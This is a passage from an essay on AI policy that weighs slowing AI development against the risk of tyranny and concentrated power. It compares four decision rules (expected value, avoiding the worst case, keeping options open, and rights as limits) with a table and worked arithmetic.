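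A slower pace would also give legislators time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

The strength of this argument depends on whether one group could get far enough ahead. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a country might use a breakthrough in a field such as AI to subdue the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would let others copy the breakthrough before it could change world politics. The short lag between closed and open models supports him so far. But a lead of a few months might be long enough if AI systems began improving themselves very quickly. A rival with the same model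 would also still need enough chips to run it.

### Who keeps the technology

Slowing AI lowers the risk of tyranny only if the rule covers everyone who might seize power. Many proposals would exempt the armed forces and intelligence agencies, or stop only some companies. If private laboratories have to pause while a government laboratory continues, the government gains the lead that makes a seizure of power possible. In the example above, the measure would then remove none of the 10 points and might add to them.

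A rule's effect on concentration depends on which developers it covers and what it slows. A pause on all the leading developers would let others catch up, while a pause on only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. Slower progress in chips might also reduce concentration, because the largest organisations benefit most from more computing power.

One answer is to make sure no one has a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the supply of chip-making equipment across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This could make it much harder for anyone to seize power, provided that each new model is too weak to overcome all copies of the previous one.

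But having more owners also creates more chances of an accident or a theft. Ten independent developers that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe together create a risk of almost 10 per cent. They may also race one another, which would make each of them more careless. Wide access is especially dangerous if the model can help someone make a pathogen. Dividing power also doesn't guarantee freedom. Caplan points out that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could be stable too, since none of their leaders would see a better way of life in a neighbouring state.

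A compromise would be to let few organisations hold the most dangerous models but give many people some control over them. For instance, a law could keep the number of developers small and require approval from outside auditors, courts and several governments for certain uses. The law would also have to bind the state's own laboratories, which is the part governments are least likely to accept.

### Four ways to decide

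The choice of decision rule matters more when nobody can measure the risks well. The table compares four rules and lists the measures that a follower of each would probably accept.

| Measure | Highest expected value | Avoiding the worst case | Keeping options open | Rights as limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A halt of a few days, then a hearing | Yes, on credible evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
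| A temporary cap on the largest training runs | Depends on the estimates | Yes, if extinction is the worst case | Yes, if it can really end | Yes |
| A permanent world authority over chips | Depends on the estimates | Yes for extinction, no for tyranny | No | Only if courts can restrain it |
| Monitoring everyone | Only against an enormous danger | Yes for extinction, no for tyranny | No | No |

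Choosing measures by **expected value** means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and picking the measure with the highest total. This can justify very intrusive measures. Michael Huemer, a philosopher with libertarian sympathies, makes such an argument in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) and presents it as the best he knows against his own side. He assumes that humanity could last another million years and that 100 trillion more people could live, so a 1 in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Like Bostrom, he considers close monitoring of everyone, including officials, as a last defence against technology that would let a single person destroy everything, and he asks readers for a better idea.

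One reader replied that the state is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed, but said this doesn't deal with the dangerous individuals. The reader's objection is stronger than Huemer allows, because his arithmetic applies equally to the risk of tyranny. A 1 in a million chance that the monitoring system produces an endless tyranny also amounts to 100 million ruined lives in expectation. With stakes this large, expected value depends almost entirely on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody knows.

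**Avoiding the worst case** often gives no answer. Extinction and lasting tyranny are both possible with or without most measures, so the worst case is the same either way. Sunstein makes a similar objection to the strong precautionary principle. A looser version of the rule is to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible. But someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome would accept a measure that cut its chance by a tenth of a percentage point and raised the chance of tyranny by 50 points. Someone who thinks tyranny is worse would make the opposite mistake.

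**Keeping options open** means preferring decisions that people can later reverse. This rule counts against permanent enforcement bodies, and also against publishing the weights of a dangerous model or racing to build superintelligence. A calculation shows why waiting can be valuable. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, and that tyranny is exactly as bad as catastrophe. A permanent measure would cut the chance of catastrophe by two-fifths in either case, and add three percentage points to the chance of tyranny.

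- Adopting it now gives an average gain of one point, since it prevents four points of catastrophe and adds three of tyranny.
- If people first find out which danger they face, they adopt it only in the 19 per cent case, where the gain is 7.6 − 3 = 4.6 points. That happens half the time, so the average gain is 2.3 points.

Waiting is therefore better unless it adds more than 1.3 points of risk, and a temporary cap on training could limit that risk. The rule fails if nobody learns anything from the research, or if the cap becomes permanent, as many emergency powers have.

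**Rights as limits** means that some acts are forbidden however many people they would save. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state may not treat the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they would probably die anyway. A person who reasons this way might reject monitoring everyone or punishing critics, but could accept tests and caps on companies' models, because a company has no comparable right to train a larger model.

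This rule protects people from officials who exaggerate a danger, but it looks much harder to defend if following it would actually mean that everyone died. Some philosophers therefore let rights give way when enough lives are at stake. Someone then has to decide how many lives are enough and how certain the danger must be. The German judges also observed that officials on the ground would rarely know enough about what was happening on board. Officials who want to monitor everyone to prevent a possible extinction would usually know even less about the threat.
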